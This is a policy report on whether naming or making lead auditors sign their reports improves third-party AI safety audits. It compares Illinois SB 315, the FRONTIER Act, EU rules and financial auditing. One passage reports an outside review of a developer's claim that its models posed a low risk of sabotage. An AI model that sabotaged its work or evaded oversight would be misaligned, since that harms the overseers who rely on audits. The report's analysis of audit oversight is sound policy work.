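# Individual accountability of auditors in third-party AI safety audits

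## What an AI safety audit is and how one person can be made answerable for it

In a third-party AI safety audit, an outside body checks an AI company's safety claims and practices against a standard, using information the company does not publish. Illinois became the first US state to require such audits when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the lead auditor, who is in charge of the audit, to sign the results.

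Intuitively, an audit of an AI developer would be more rigorous if a named person had to answer for it, because people take more care over work that carries their name. But an auditor whose career is at stake might also put in writing only what nobody can fault. AI auditing is too new for its own record to settle the question. Most of the evidence comes from financial auditing, where several countries have changed their rules on who signs an audit report and researchers have compared audits before and after.

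### Audits, evaluations and verification

People in the field use the word "audit" loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "third-party assessments" to mean evaluations that outsiders run on models. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues use "audit" broadly enough to include exploratory tests and continuing monitoring. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish the terms more carefully in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Several of them work at organisations that carry out such assessments and have a stake in the field's growth, though this matters more for their recommendations than for their terminology.

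Verification, in their usage, means confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as a developer's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An audit may involve verification and evaluation. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that the stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both.

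Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, unless certain safeguards work. A model evaluation would consist of giving the model relevant tasks and scoring its answers. Verifying a single claim might mean confirming that the developer tested the model it released and not an earlier version. An auditor would want both results and would also ask who set the threshold for "substantially help", whether the safety team approved the release under deadline pressure, whether the safeguards stayed on afterwards, and whether they cover the copies of the model that the company's own staff use.

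Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, failures of information security, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Auditors would examine model internals, training processes and records of decisions, and would interview staff. Stein and colleagues instead divide audits into those of governance, security and models. They also split the work into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence, and judging the evidence and writing the report.

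Individual accountability has most to do with the parts of an audit that require judgment, because the identity and incentives of the person in charge are most likely to matter there. Two competent people who run the same benchmark on the same model should get roughly the same score, but two auditors with the same documents could disagree about whether a company's safeguards are good enough, or about whether to ask for another month and another fifty documents.

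Readers of early audits already have to rely on the reviewers' reading of evidence that the public will never see. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave the reviewers redacted and unredacted drafts. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits in their sense, at the lowest of the assurance levels they define. For a later document, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on a draft of an internal review at Anthropic and on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions, so no outsider could rerun the exercise.

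Some audits and assessments cover much less. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design in which outsiders try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by a developer. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the Illinois audit relatively modest because the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own published safety framework and does not judge what the model can do or whether the safeguards are adequate. An auditor could therefore correctly certify that a company had complied with a weak framework. Personal accountability would not fix that, since the auditor would have done nothing wrong.

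### Who does the work in late 2026

A few small research organisations do much of the deepest work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", and that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first assessors in a pilot of "embedded" assessments, in which outsiders work with access to some of the company's internal models and information. Among government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and, according to Brundage and colleagues, found problems that developers then fixed.

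Accounting and certification firms want part of this market. *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues, 2026) promotes independent AI assurance on behalf of the accounting firm EY. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai has a commercial interest in the answer, as the head of an assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Demand is about to grow. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reports that AI labs have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

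How close these arrangements come to an audit depends on their terms. Transluce, a non-profit, is unusually frank about its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It gets six weeks with a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's internal evaluations. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI has not released. One safety researcher complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors at OpenAI seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

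Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that nobody has set a standard for a rigorous AI audit. He quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies and who argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, go further and argue that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. This makes it hard to hold a lead auditor to account, because established professions discipline members by showing that their work fell below an agreed standard, and AI auditing does not yet have much of one.

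### How a financial audit works

Most countries require publicly traded companies to have an outside firm audit their accounts every year. A company's managers prepare the accounts. A committee of its board usually picks the audit firm and negotiates the fee, often subject to a shareholder vote. The company pays the fee, so it is both the client and the subject of the audit, which has long troubled the profession.

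The audit team decides where a serious error is most likely, sets a size below which errors do not matter (about 5% of pre-tax profit is a common rule of thumb), and tests samples of transactions rather than all of them. Team members write to banks to confirm balances, count stock in warehouses, and question managers about estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. The firm then issues an opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture, in all important respects, under the accounting standards. A clean opinion offers reasonable assurance, not a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues mention a persistent "expectations gap" between the public, which tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, and auditors, who understand their task more modestly.

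The firm issues the opinion, but one person, the engagement partner, runs the audit. This partner is normally a co-owner of the firm and directs a team that can number in the hundreds for a multinational company. The partner decides how much evidence is enough and whether to give way when the client's finance chief insists on a flattering estimate. A second partner who did not work on the audit, the engagement quality reviewer, must review and approve the most important judgements before the firm releases its report.

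A regulator oversees both partners. In the United States this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed amid an accounting fraud. Its inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They choose a sample of audits, read the working papers and question the teams. The board can fine firms and individuals and can bar people from auditing listed companies. AI auditing has no such body, though Brundage and colleagues recommend creating one modeled on the PCAOB.

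The lead auditor of an AI developer corresponds to the engagement partner in a financial audit. The comparison is loose in places because an engagement partner works inside a large firm with manuals, a reviewer and decades of precedent, and applies accounting standards that the client did not write.

### Six forms of individual accountability

Audit firms already have something to lose. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a campaign group's article, gives the standard example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. A firm's reputation, however, rests on thousands of audits, and the partner who bends on one of them loses only a small share of it. Individual accountability is an attempt to put more of the consequences on the person who made the decision. It can take at least six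 forms:

1. The regulator knows who led the audit. A supervisor with that information could notice that one person had led three audits of developers that later suffered serious incidents, even if nobody else could. PCAOB inspectors knew who the engagement partners were for years before American investors did.
2. The public can learn the name. A firm might list the lead auditor in a filing or on a website, with no signature anywhere. The United States chose this arrangement for financial audits.
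3. The lead auditor signs the report in their own name. This need not involve publicity, since a person can sign a document that only the developer's board will read.
4. Outsiders can consult the person's track record, meaning their past audits and how those turned out. A name alone does not supply this. Someone has to collect the audits, link them to outcomes and publish the result, and could even do so under a code number with the name withheld.
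5. A regulator or professional body can impose a personal sanction, such as a fine, a suspension or the loss of a licence. American regulators suspended individual accountants long before investors could look up who had led a given audit.
6. A court can order the person to pay damages to those who relied on the audit. British company law keeps this apart from signing: the partner who signs takes on no civil liability by doing so that the partner would not have had anyway.

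Lawmakers often combine several of these, and newspaper accounts tend to treat them as one, but interpreting the evidence requires distinguishing them. If a country introduces signatures where investors already knew the partners' names, a study of the change measures only the effect of signing. If it introduces signatures and names together, a study cannot easily separate their effects. Even if a study found that signatures achieve little, fines might still achieve a lot.

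It also matters who receives the information. In the Transluce pilot, OpenAI reviews and approves each staff member Transluce sends, so it knows who is assessing it. There are decent reasons for this, since OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But the review also identifies the assessors to the party with the most to gain from a lenient report, and it does not by itself establish any of the six forms above.

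### How researchers measure audit quality

Audit quality means how likely an audit is to both find a serious problem and report it. If an auditor has an 80% chance of discovering a serious misstatement and a 50% chance of reporting it once discovered, the chance that it is both found and reported is 40%. Discovery depends mostly on skill and effort, and reporting depends mostly on willingness to upset the client. Individual accountability might improve either one.

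Outsiders can observe neither. They see only the finished accounts, after any argument between auditor and client has ended, so researchers rely on indirect signs.

The most common sign is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the gap between a company's reported profit and the cash its business brought in, and they rest on estimates that managers can push up or down. Some gap is normal, since a growing company books sales before customers pay. To estimate how much is normal, researchers use variants of a model that the accounting scholar Jennifer Jones published in 1991:

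$$\frac{TA}{A} = \alpha\,\frac{1}{A} + \beta_1\,\frac{\Delta REV}{A} + \beta_2\,\frac{PPE}{A} + \varepsilon$$

Here *TA* is total accruals, *A* the previous year's assets, *ΔREV* the change in revenue and *PPE* the value of property, plant and equipment. Researchers usually estimate the coefficients from other companies in the same industry and year. The leftover term, *ε*, is the abnormal accrual. Suppose a company has assets of 1,000, a profit of 100 and operating cash flow of 60. Its accruals are 40, or 4% of assets. If the model predicts 2.5%, the remaining 1.5% is abnormal, or 15 of the 100 in profit. A sceptical auditor might have made the company reduce that figure. But the company may also have had an unusual year for honest reasons that the model does not include. Abnormal accruals are a noisy measure, so a study needs a large number of companies to produce an informative average.

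Researchers also look at companies that narrowly meet a profit target, such as by earning $1.01 a share when analysts had forecast $1.00. When far more companies land just above the target than just below it, some of them have probably adjusted their figures. The measure is imperfect because a manager can also reach the target by cutting the research budget, which is not the auditor's responsibility, or by persuading analysts to lower their forecast beforehand.

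A restatement, in which a company withdraws its published accounts and corrects them, is much stronger evidence that an audit failed. But restatements are rare and can come years late, and errors that nobody discovers are never counted. A vigilant new auditor can also make a company's record look worse by uncovering old mistakes.

Counting qualified opinions, in which the auditor states a reservation about the accounts, has the advantage of measuring something the auditor decides. A higher rate may reflect courage, but it may equally reflect self-protection or a worse set of clients. The US securities regulator does not normally accept accounts with a qualified opinion, so American studies tend to count warnings that a company may not survive the coming year.

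Inspection findings are the most direct measure of an auditor's work, because inspectors read the files. But inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the failure rate is a poor guide to audits in general, and a file can be tidy even when the auditor's judgement was bad. The PCAOB's published reports also describe flawed audits without identifying the client. Fees are used as a measure of effort, on the assumption that more hours cost more. But a higher fee can also mean that the auditor is charging for extra risk or has little competition, and a very large fee may make the auditor reluctant to lose the client.

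Restatements, qualified opinions, inspection findings and fees have possible counterparts in AI auditing. For instance, a developer could withdraw and correct a safety report, much as a company restates its accounts. But much of the research on signatures depends on accruals and profit targets, which have no counterpart in AI auditing.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a country starts requiring engagement partners to sign their reports, and abnormal accruals then fall. The signature requirement may be the cause, or accruals might have fallen anyway because the economy calmed down or accounting standards improved. Researchers can use a method called difference-in-differences to separate the two. They subtract the change in a similar group not covered by the rule from the change in the group it covered.

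In this example, with invented numbers, the figures are average abnormal accruals as a percentage of assets, ignoring whether they raised or lowered profit:

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the new rule | 6.0 | 4.8 | −1.2 |
| Country without it | 5.5 | 4.9 | −0.6 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is −1.2 − (−0.6) = −0.6, so half of the 1.2-point fall would have happened without the rule. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the rule's effect at the full 1.2 points. Comparing the two countries only after the rule would show a gap of 0.1, making it look as if the rule did almost nothing.

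That conclusion assumes that accruals in the two countries would have changed by the same amount if neither had adopted the rule. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers look at earlier years. If accruals in the two countries moved in parallel for five years before the rule, the assumption is more believable, but not proven.

The comparison usually fails because a second reform took effect at the same time. If the country with the new rule also began stricter inspections that year, and the inspections alone lowered abnormal accruals by 0.4 points, the signature would account for only 0.2 points of the 0.6-point drop, and the table would not show this. This happens often because governments tend to introduce several audit reforms together after a scandal. A large sample offers limited protection, since data on five thousand companies in a single country still cover only one decision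 to adopt the rule, along with everything else that changed there that year.

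## What AI laws and bills require of the lead auditor

Two American texts provide for one person to sign an AI safety audit: the Illinois act usually known by its bill number, SB 315, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill. The federal bill contains two reviews, a compliance audit much like the one in Illinois and a deeper assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that would need a federal licence. In all three reviews somebody learns who was in charge, but neither text sets a penalty for that person if the work was careless.

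| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator knows the name | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes, with contact details |
| Public can learn the name | Probably | Probably | Developer may withhold it |
| Lead auditor signs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public track record | No register | No register | No register |
| Personal sanction | None | None | None, though the IVO can lose its licence |
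| Damages | Ordinary law | Ordinary law | IVO largely immune, individual unclear |

### Illinois SB 315

The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Illinois Senate Democrats, whose member Mary Edly-Allen sponsored the bill, say that Anthropic supported it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, as Dougherty reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to hire an auditor starts a year later, so the act requires no signature before 2028.

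The duty applies to a developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's main section, which requires it to publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also list everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and include "the signature of the lead auditor certifying the results of the audit".

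The act does not define "lead auditor" or use the term anywhere else. Its competence requirements apply only to the audit organisation, which must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but the person who signs need not be one of them. An audit firm could therefore appoint a senior person who did little work on the audit, or a junior person it is willing to lose if something goes wrong. Financial auditing standards prevent much of this by specifying what an engagement partner must supervise and review. The Illinois act relies on "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for AI.

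The developer, not the auditor, decides what to redact before publishing the report, which it must do within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The auditor's privacy is not a permitted reason. A developer could argue that naming someone who knows its security weaknesses would endanger its cybersecurity, or that threats against an auditor are a matter of public safety. Neither argument would be plausible for every audit, so the public should normally learn who signed the report. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the same redacted copy, so in the rare case where a developer removed the name, they might not see it either.

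The act's penalties apply only to developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation, such as skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. The act sets no fine for an auditor who signs a careless or even false report, and it creates no auditor licence that could be revoked.

The act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but it leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place. A developer could sue its auditor for breach of contract, and an accident victim could try to sue for negligence. The victim would have to persuade a court that an auditor owes a duty of care to strangers, which is hard.

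The act lets a developer protect its secrets by making auditors read documents on its premises and restricting them from taking notes or keeping copies. These limits are understandable when the documents describe how to steal a model, but they may matter as much as the missing penalty. Anyone who later wanted to judge the lead auditor's work would need to see what the lead auditor saw, and so would a lead auditor who wanted to defend the work. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, but the act sets no such rule for the evidence behind the report.

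The signature clause came from California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to hire an outside auditor each year. Its list of what the audit report must contain ended with the lead auditor's signature, in the same words that Illinois later used. The item on internal controls, which includes the phrase "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", is also nearly identical in the two texts.

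California's vetoed SB 1047 prohibited an auditor from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in the report, with a civil fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones. The fine was small, and since "auditor" could mean the firm, it might never have reached the person who signed. The law Illinois enacted, SB 315, has no equivalent penalty for auditors, though it adds the list of personnel and the disclosure of their conflicts.

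### The FRONTIER Act's two signatures

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte of California. They drew the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). They introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees the same day. OpenAI endorsed it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In September LegiScan still showed no step after the referral, and Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. The bill's details could easily change before any vote.

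The bill classifies developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Both need a yearly compliance audit, and very large developers also need an IVO.

The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois model, including the list of personnel and the lead auditor's signature. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own published framework. As in Illinois, only the developer faces fines, which can reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. Unlike the Illinois model, it requires a developer that redacts the published report to send the government an unredacted copy, so the Commerce Department would always know who signed.

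The IVO has a harder job because it must judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough. The bill's standard is that the safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. No accounting standard requires an engagement partner to make a judgment like this. Two honest experts could put the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at one in a thousand and one in a million, and so reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

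The person in charge of this assessment, whom the bill calls the "lead assessment partner or equivalent responsible official", signs a certificate with four parts:

- the report is accurate and omits nothing material;
- the IVO was qualified to do the work;
- the IVO is free from conflicts of interest;
- the assessment complied with the Commerce Department's rules.

A careful partner can check most of this against records. The statement about accuracy is much riskier to sign, because it has no qualifier such as "to the best of my knowledge". If the developer deceived the partner, the partner would have certified something false despite doing excellent work. The report must describe any limits on the IVO's access, which gives the partner some protection, but only against gaps the partner knew about.

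The partner signs a second document a few weeks later. The developer has 14 days after receiving the report to describe how it will fix the problems, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate. Since reports are due at least every six months, a partner could expect to sign about four documents a year for one developer, and more if new information overturns an earlier finding. The opinion probably exposes the partner's judgement more than the certificate does, because the partner has a week to decide whether measures, some of them only planned, would make a model acceptably safe.

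The government would know who this person is. The IVO sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, and the developer must later file the partner's name, business address, email address and telephone number. Officials can also demand the unredacted report and its supporting material, which the IVO must keep for at least five years. An inspector would therefore have records to examine, unlike in Illinois.

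If the bill passed as written, the public might never learn who judged a developer's framework adequate. The developer publishes a version of the IVO report that may omit "personally identifiable information", such as a person's name, where reasonably necessary. A federal or participating state official who thinks a redaction goes too far can ask for a review, but a journalist or customer cannot, and the reports are exempt from freedom of information requests. The redaction rule for the compliance audit does not provide for omitting personal information, so readers could probably learn who checked that the company followed its own framework.

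There are decent reasons to protect the partner's privacy. The IVO must refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of deciding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could then suspend its development or use. Someone who can trigger such an emergency order against a leading AI model could attract threats, bribes and foreign intelligence services. But a financial audit partner's judgement can also destroy a company, and several countries publish those partners' names.

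### What stands behind the IVO partner's signature

The main threat to an IVO under the bill is losing its licence. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue licences and would have to revoke one for any of several reasons, including a misleading application, a loss of independence from the AI industry, or outdated methods. Most importantly, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to achieve acceptable safeguards, unless it could show both that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry them out.

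This rule is severe because it takes little account of how careful the IVO was. An organisation that did everything a reasonable expert would do, but missed a kind of failure nobody had seen before, would still have no defence. The rule also gives IVOs a reason to list every conceivable weakness and recommend a correction for each. An assessor who lists eighty weaknesses is safer than one who lists only the five that matter, though the second report is more useful. The client may press for a shorter list, since it pays for the assessment and has to answer every recommendation.

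How much the threat of losing the licence affects the partner depends on the size of the organisation. In a non-profit with thirty staff, the partner could lose a job and a life's work, so the sanction on the organisation is nearly a personal one. In a global accounting firm, the AI practice is a small part of the business, and the partner could move to another department. The licensing provisions would not stop the same person from joining a rival IVO and signing its reports the following month. The Under Secretary may make other rules that are reasonably necessary to run the licensing system and might try to use that power to bar individuals, but the bill does not clearly authorise this.

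The bill does prohibit an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission. This prohibition resembles the one in SB 1047 but carries no fine. Section 5, which governs IVOs, sets civil penalties for very large developers that break specified duties, but none for the IVO or the person who signs. The consequence for the IVO would again be the loss of its licence.

A partner who lied in a report to the Commerce Department could still go to prison, because general federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. But prosecutors would have to prove the lie, so the law is of little use against an honest partner who tested too little or accepted the developer's explanations too readily. Audits probably fail more often in these ways than through dishonesty.

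Civil claims against a licensed IVO would rarely succeed, because the bill gives it broad immunity. Nobody could sue it for losses arising from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, a person must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. Recklessness is not enough, and the claimant must prove every element by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that acted consistently with its obligations and the applicable rules cannot have committed wilful misconduct.

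Suppose an IVO certifies a developer's safeguards after barely looking at them, and the model then helps someone release a pathogen that kills 60 people. The families would have no claim against the IVO unless they could show something close to an intention to do wrong. If the model instead carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property and injured nobody, the bill would also count that as a catastrophe. The owners could recover nothing from the IVO, even if its partner had lied, because the exception does not cover property. Yet an accident that killed only ten people might leave the IVO more exposed, because harm on that scale falls below the bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk and ordinary law would seem to apply.

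It is unclear whether the immunity also protects the partner. The bill gives it to "an IVO", defined as a licensed organisation, and a partner is not one, except perhaps where an individual holds the licence alone. The vaccine law, by contrast, expressly protects the officials, agents and employees of the companies it covers. The FRONTIER Act borrows that law's definition of misconduct but not this extension. It does apply an IVO's obligations to subcontractors, so its drafters knew how to extend a provision beyond the organisation. Read literally, the bill would let victims sue the partner for ordinary negligence while the firm stayed immune.

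A court might reject that reading. The firm would normally have to cover its partner's legal costs and damages, so suits against partners would bring back the liability that Congress meant to remove. The exception for wilful misconduct would also make little sense if victims could avoid it by suing the individual. These are good arguments, but a partner deciding whether to sign would not want to rely on them and would probably demand an indemnity or expensive insurance. Under one reading, the signer faces more legal risk than anyone else at the firm, and under the other, almost none. Congress could settle the matter by specifying whether the protection covers partners and employees.

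The immunity is also odd because it protects the auditor making the more consequential judgement. A licensed IVO that decides whether a model is safe enough has a great deal of protection from negligence claims, while an unlicensed auditor doing a compliance audit, which only checks whether a developer followed its framework, has none. The usual argument for such protection is that nobody would enter the market if liability for one pandemic could bankrupt them, and this is probably right for small non-profits. It is a weaker reason to protect individuals from losing a licence to practise, since a regulator could suspend one without bankrupting anyone, but the bill does not create an individual licence.

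California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that approved private bodies certify AI developers, which would have given the developers a defence against some lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act instead gives legal protection to the assessor. Published accounts conflict on what happened to SB 813. Under another Californian bill of 2025, AB 1405, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, and members of the public could report auditors' misconduct to it. That bill came closer than either federal review to supporting a track record. Connecticut has planned a pilot of IVOs.

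A federal law could replace Illinois's signature requirement with its own. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte promotes the FRONTIER Act as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. SB 315 already lets Illinois accept compliance with a federal law in place of the state's own requirements if the federal law requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict.

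### European Union rules

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires yearly outside audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It does not regulate AI development as such, but platforms have already been through its audits, while no audit has yet taken place under the American rules for AI.

Article 37 of the act focuses on the audit organisation. The audit report must include the organisation's name and address, a declaration of its interests, and an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform pays for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The organisation must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, but this limit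 applies only to the organisation, so one person could lead all ten audits.

The European Commission set out how to carry out the audits in Delegated Regulation 2024/436. Its template for the audit report has a space for each team member's name, responsibilities and work, and ends with a signature block that shows who signs and for which organisation. Unlike the Illinois list, this lets a regulator see who was responsible for what. The platform may remove confidential information before it publishes the report, so regulators may learn more about the team than the public does.

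Fines under the Digital Services Act fall on the platform and can reach 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Like Illinois, European law therefore identifies the auditors but punishes only the company they audit.

For general-purpose AI models, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks commit to having independent external evaluators test those models. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed an assessment, or if they searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. Under the code, evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill and good information security, but no individual has to sign the results. Most of the work the code describes is evaluation in the narrow sense, where a signature would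 matter less than it does for an auditor's overall judgement.

### The White House accord

Some developers will hire auditors before any of these American duties begin. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns the AI company xAI) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls", engage an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether the steps will later become law.

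As Rugaber and colleagues describe them, these steps don't specify who leads the audit, who signs it or whether anyone outside the company reads it. The board committee and the executives whose controls are under review would presumably know the lead auditor. A company could ask for a personal signature in its contract, or an audit firm could offer one, but the accord gives neither a reason to.

The timetable makes it even harder to hold anyone to account. Stan reports that each company must hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 but has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place. The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check are due, and the companies have not agreed on a deadline for finishing the audits.

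## Why being named might make an auditor more careful, or less

Under the Illinois act, a lead auditor who signs a careless report pays no fine and loses no licence. If signing improves the audit anyway, it must be by changing how the auditor thinks or by putting their reputation at risk. Psychologists have studied how people reason when they expect to have to explain themselves, and economists have modelled what auditors do when a bad audit could damage their reputation. Both conclude that accountability can make judgement better or worse, depending on the details.

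### Answering to an audience

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed psychological research on when having to justify a judgement reduces people's biases, has no effect, or makes the biases worse. They concluded that it helps only under fairly narrow conditions. People think harder and more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also care about how they reached the judgement, not only whether it turned out to be right. It helps further if the audience is well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask.

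People generally want the approval of those they answer to, and when they know what that audience thinks, they can get it easily by agreeing. Otherwise, they have to imagine objections from several points of view and check whether the evidence answers them. Professionals can also be drawn towards agreement. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, simulated a meeting about advertising copy. Accountability sometimes led participants to emphasise what the people they felt accountable to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information.

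People who learn that they will be held accountable only after they have committed to a decision tend to spend their effort defending it. People who are accountable only for the result have a reason to stick with a failing choice, since admitting the failure means being judged to have failed. If they are accountable for the process instead, they can change course and still show that they acted sensibly. Trying harder also doesn't give people knowledge they lack, which limits what accountability can do in AI auditing, where few methods are settled.

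Accountability can also do harm. Hall (2015) cites studies that linked it to wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. In an interview with Beck for *The Atlantic*, Tetlock said accountability almost always affects decisions but does not always improve them. He described it as a matter of "who must answer to whom for what under what ground rules".

A signature on an AI safety audit meets some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions better than others. The lead auditor sees the developer every week and knows it wants a clean report. Publishing the auditor's name adds audiences who want different things, such as investors and safety campaigners, and the auditor cannot agree with them all. If only the developer knows the name, as could happen under the White House accord, all the pressure is towards leniency.

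The Illinois act does not require the audit firm to choose its lead auditor at the start. A firm could choose the signer after the team had reached its conclusions, and that person would then mostly look for reasons to agree with them. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the firm to choose the signer before work begins.

The hardest condition to meet is that the audience be interested in how the auditor reached the judgement. Most people will look up who signed an audit only after something has gone wrong, when they already know the outcome. To examine the auditor's reasoning, they would need the working papers, which Illinois does not require anybody to keep. The FRONTIER Act does require IVOs to keep them, but an IVO's risk of losing its licence under the bill still depends heavily on the outcome, that is, on whether the model's safeguards later prove acceptable.

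### What a partner has to lose

Economists treat an audit firm as a team. Bengt Holmström's 1982 paper became the standard analysis of why team members shirk. Each member does all of their own extra work but receives only a share of what it earns. If 200 partners split a firm's profits equally, a partner whose extra work saves the firm $100,000 receives only $500 of it. Holmström showed that when nobody can observe individual effort, no way of dividing all of the team's income among its members fully solves the problem. In theory, an outsider can solve it by collecting a penalty when the team does badly. Naming works differently, by letting people trace a bad audit to the person who led it.

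In Jean Tirole's 1996 theory of collective reputation, outsiders know little about each member's past and so judge them partly by the group. A partner who cuts corners therefore damages a reputation that the whole firm shares. The theory also explains why a bad reputation can outlast the people who caused it. Honest newcomers to a distrusted firm get little credit for their honesty, which weakens their reason to stay honest. Naming would help a careful auditor at such a firm to be judged separately from it.

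Linda DeAngelo made the opposing case in 1981, arguing that large audit firms already have good reasons to report what they find. Every client is a source of future profit, and a firm that hides a problem for one client risks losing the others if people find out. Larger firms have more clients to lose, so they should supervise their partners closely whether or not the public knows who those partners are.

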